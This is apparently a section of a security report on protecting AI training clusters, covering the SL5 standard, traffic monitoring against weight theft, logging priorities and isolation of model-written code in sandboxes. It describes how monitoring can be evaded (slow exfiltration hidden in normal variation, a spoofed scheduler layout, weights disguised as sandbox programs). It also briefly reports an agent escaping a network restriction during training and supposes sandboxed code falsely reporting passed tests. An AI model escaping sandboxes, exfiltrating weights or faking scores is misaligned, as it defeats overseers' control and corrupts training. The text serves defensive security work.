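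Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. An unofficial copy of its *security architecture* page describes a network with no external connections. Model weights stay in isolated enclaves that run only approved software, and no enclave may span more than one facility. Transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media if they exceed a bandwidth limit.

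According to the *open questions* page in the same copy, this last rule would significantly constrain training across several sites, or rule it out, unless someone finds a way to secure the network links. The architecture page mentions one speculative alternative, in which sites exchange gradients once a day by physical media. At ten seconds per step, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, whereas the two-site version of the example job combines its gradients after every step. Before using this method, the owner would have to show that the model still learned as well.

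### Monitoring a job that repeats itself

Training traffic is unusually predictable. The same ranks exchange about the same amount of data in the same order at every step, so a connection between two nodes that don't normally communicate should stand out. The amount of traffic is much less informative. A thief who sends 1 megabit a second uses only 1/400,000 of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link, which normal variation would hide. Monitoring should therefore focus mainly on which machines communicate.

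Such records take little space. The example job has 32,512 pairs of ranks that communicate over the network. One 100-byte record for each pair at each step would total about 28 GB a day, while a full copy of the gradient traffic would take about 125 TB per step.

Despite this, Guo and colleagues give logging in the computing zone the lowest priority in their draft overlay, after the management, access and storage zones, in that order. They worry that thousands of nodes would record the same event and that the volume of logs would slow the system. This order is reasonable for ordinary system logs, because an intruder can do more damage in the management zone. But in a training cluster, an intruder in the computing zone can steal weights or falsify gradients without entering any other zone, and recording connections would add little overhead.

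The draft also says that scanning one of several identical nodes for vulnerabilities may be enough. Such a scan would find a flaw that all 2,048 nodes share, but it would miss an intruder who had changed just one of them.

An intruder with root access can falsify a node's own records, so the operator should collect records from switches or DPUs and send them to a server that compute nodes cannot alter. Guo and colleagues warn that large data flows can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools, and they suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic on external connections so that the original isn't delayed. Restricting outbound traffic would also leave much less to inspect.

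False alarms may be the main practical problem. Restarts and replaced nodes change which nodes communicate with each other, and jobs with expert parallelism have less regular traffic. If a detector checked every node once an hour and raised a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, the example job would have about five false alarms a day. The detector should get the current layout from the scheduler so that it does not flag a new spare as an intruder. An intruder who controls the scheduler could exploit this by adding their own machine to the layout.

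Published results for other attacks, such as *Bedrock*'s tests on RDMA connections, are a poor guide to how well such monitoring would detect a slow theft. An operator can measure detection on their own cluster by having a team try to steal harmless data of the same size as the model weights. RAND's tests for SL4 include both automated and manual attempts to remove weights.

### Code that the model writes

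Some training runs execute code that nobody has reviewed. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. If the task is to write software, the developer has to run the model's code to see whether it works. A model learning to act as an agent may also issue commands, open files and call other services over many steps.

Developers usually run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, but code can escape from a sandbox as it can from an ordinary container. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past a network restriction. An operator should therefore not rely on the sandbox alone. If the sandbox shares a node with training ranks, escaped code may reach the weights, the fabric and any keys stored on the host.

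Model-written code should run on separate nodes with no weights, no connection to the gradient network and no credentials for the rest of the cluster. The operator can erase each sandbox after its task. The draft overlay already recommends isolating user-written software, and the case for isolating code that no person has read is stronger.

The nodes that generate the model's answers also need protection from this code. A developer may pack the model onto fewer of these nodes to make them faster. With 80 GB of memory per accelerator, four nodes could hold the model's full 2 TB, which the training pipeline spreads across 64. Running sandboxes on the same nodes would save some network traffic but put untrusted code next to the complete model.

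Even a narrow connection to the sandboxes can leak the model's weights. If the model writes 10,000 programs of 10 kilobytes each in every ten-second step, the connection must carry 80 megabits a second. At that rate, an intruder on the training side could disguise weights as programs and move all 2 TB to the sandbox nodes in about 56 hours. Those nodes therefore need a tight limit on outgoing traffic, or no outside connection. When a task requires web pages, the operator can often provide stored copies.

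The sandbox also sends back results that affect training. Code that takes control of its sandbox could report that it had passed every test, and the optimizer would then reinforce whatever the model had done to get that score. The developer can make this harder by running the scoring program on another machine, where the model's code cannot change it.
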